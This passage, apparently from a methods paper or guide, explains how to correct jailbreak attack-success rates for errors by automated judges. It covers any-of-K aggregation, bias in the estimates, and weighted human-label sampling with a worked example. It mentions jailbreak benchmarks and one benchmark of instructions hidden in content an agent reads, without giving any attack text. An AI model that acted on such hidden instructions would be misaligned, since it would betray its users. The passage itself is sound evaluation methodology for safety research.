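Estimating a separate error rate for each combination of attack and target model requires many labels. A study with five attacks and four target models has 20 combinations, so 200 labels for each would total 4,000. Pooling similar combinations is reasonable if a smaller sample from each shows similar errors, but a small sample can miss a large difference.

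### Correcting any-of-K results

These formulas all describe single answers, and applying them to a finished any-of-K ASR can leave nearly all of the error. With the HarmBench classifier's false positive rate of 16%, independent errors and ten answers per request, a perfectly safe model would have a measured any-of-10 ASR of 82%. Multiplying that by precision gives 69%. Applying Rogan-Gladen with the single-answer error rates still gives about 82%, because it subtracts the false positives expected from one answer rather than ten.

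Researchers have to correct for judge error before they aggregate. For each request, they take the share of answers that the judge flagged and correct it to estimate p, the chance that a single answer is truly harmful. They then calculate 1 − (1 − p)^K, the chance that at least one of K answers is harmful, and average the results over requests. For the safe model, the expected share flagged is 16%, which corrects to zero.

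Noise can bias even this method. With ten answers to a request, the judge will sometimes flag three or four by chance, which gives a positive estimate of p, while requests with no flags give a negative one. If researchers replace the negative estimates with zero, they no longer offset the positive ones, and the safe model gets an any-of-10 rate of about 30%. With 100 answers per request, the rate is still about 14%. Fitting one distribution of p to all the requests, with the judge's error rates built in, should reduce this bias, but it would still give wrong results if the judge's errors clustered on particular requests.

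Alternatively, researchers can validate the whole process of selecting and combining answers as a single test, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends. They could draw a random sample of requests, some counted as broken and some not, and have people decide whether each one really produced a harmful answer. The EIF formula then applies to requests instead of answers. For best-of-N selection, people need to read only the answer the judge picked for each request. For an any-of-K rule, they may have to read all K answers to confirm that a request was never broken, which soon becomes impractical.

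### Drawing the human-labelled sample

A simple random sample is the easiest to analyse, but it wastes labels when most answers are refusals. Researchers can oversample flagged answers if they record each answer's chance of selection and weight its label by 1 divided by that chance.

Suppose the judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 answers. People label 200 of the flagged answers and 200 of the other 9,000, so each labeled answer represents 5 answers in the first group and 45 in the second. They find 120 harmful answers in the first sample and 4 in the second.

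| | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are harmful | 31% | 7.8% |
| Recall | 97% | 77% |
| False positive rate | 29% | 4.3% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |

Without weights, the judge appears to catch nearly every harmful answer and to flag far too many harmless ones. Weighting corrects both estimates. Precision doesn't change, because every flagged answer had the same chance of selection.

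Weighting can't correct a sample in which some answers had no chance of selection. The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are subject to verification bias because they cover only flagged answers, so no weights could recover the judge's recall from them.

Recall is still uncertain because it depends on only four harmful answers in the unflagged group. The 95% interval for the number of missed answers is about 50 to 450, which corresponds to recall between 57% and 92%.

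Some designs concentrate labels where the judge is likely to be wrong. *Metric Match* (2026) describes importance sampling, which favours the answers expected to add most to the estimate's uncertainty. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that uneven sampling saves the most labels when the judge is reliable on one large group and unreliable on another. Jailbreak data often look like this, with many plain refusals and fewer answers that partly comply. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) adds selection weights to PPI++ so that its intervals stay valid when some answers are more likely to be labelled than others.

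*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, used a design of this kind. People who could not see the judges' verdicts labelled 119 random runs and 100 chosen from those on which a committee of judges disagreed. The committee agreed closely with the human consensus (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92), while GPT-4o-mini alone had a precision of 71% and a recall of 60%. Nearly half of the sample was chosen from runs the judges disagreed on, which are harder to judge, so figures computed without weights probably understate how well a judge does on ordinary runs.

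Labelling mistakes matter most among the unflagged answers, where each label has the most weight. If the labellers wrongly call 1% of harmless answers harmful, about two of the four misses in the example are labelling mistakes, and the judge's recall is closer to 87% than 77%. Having a second person independently label all 200 unflagged answers would expose many of these mistakes with modest extra work.
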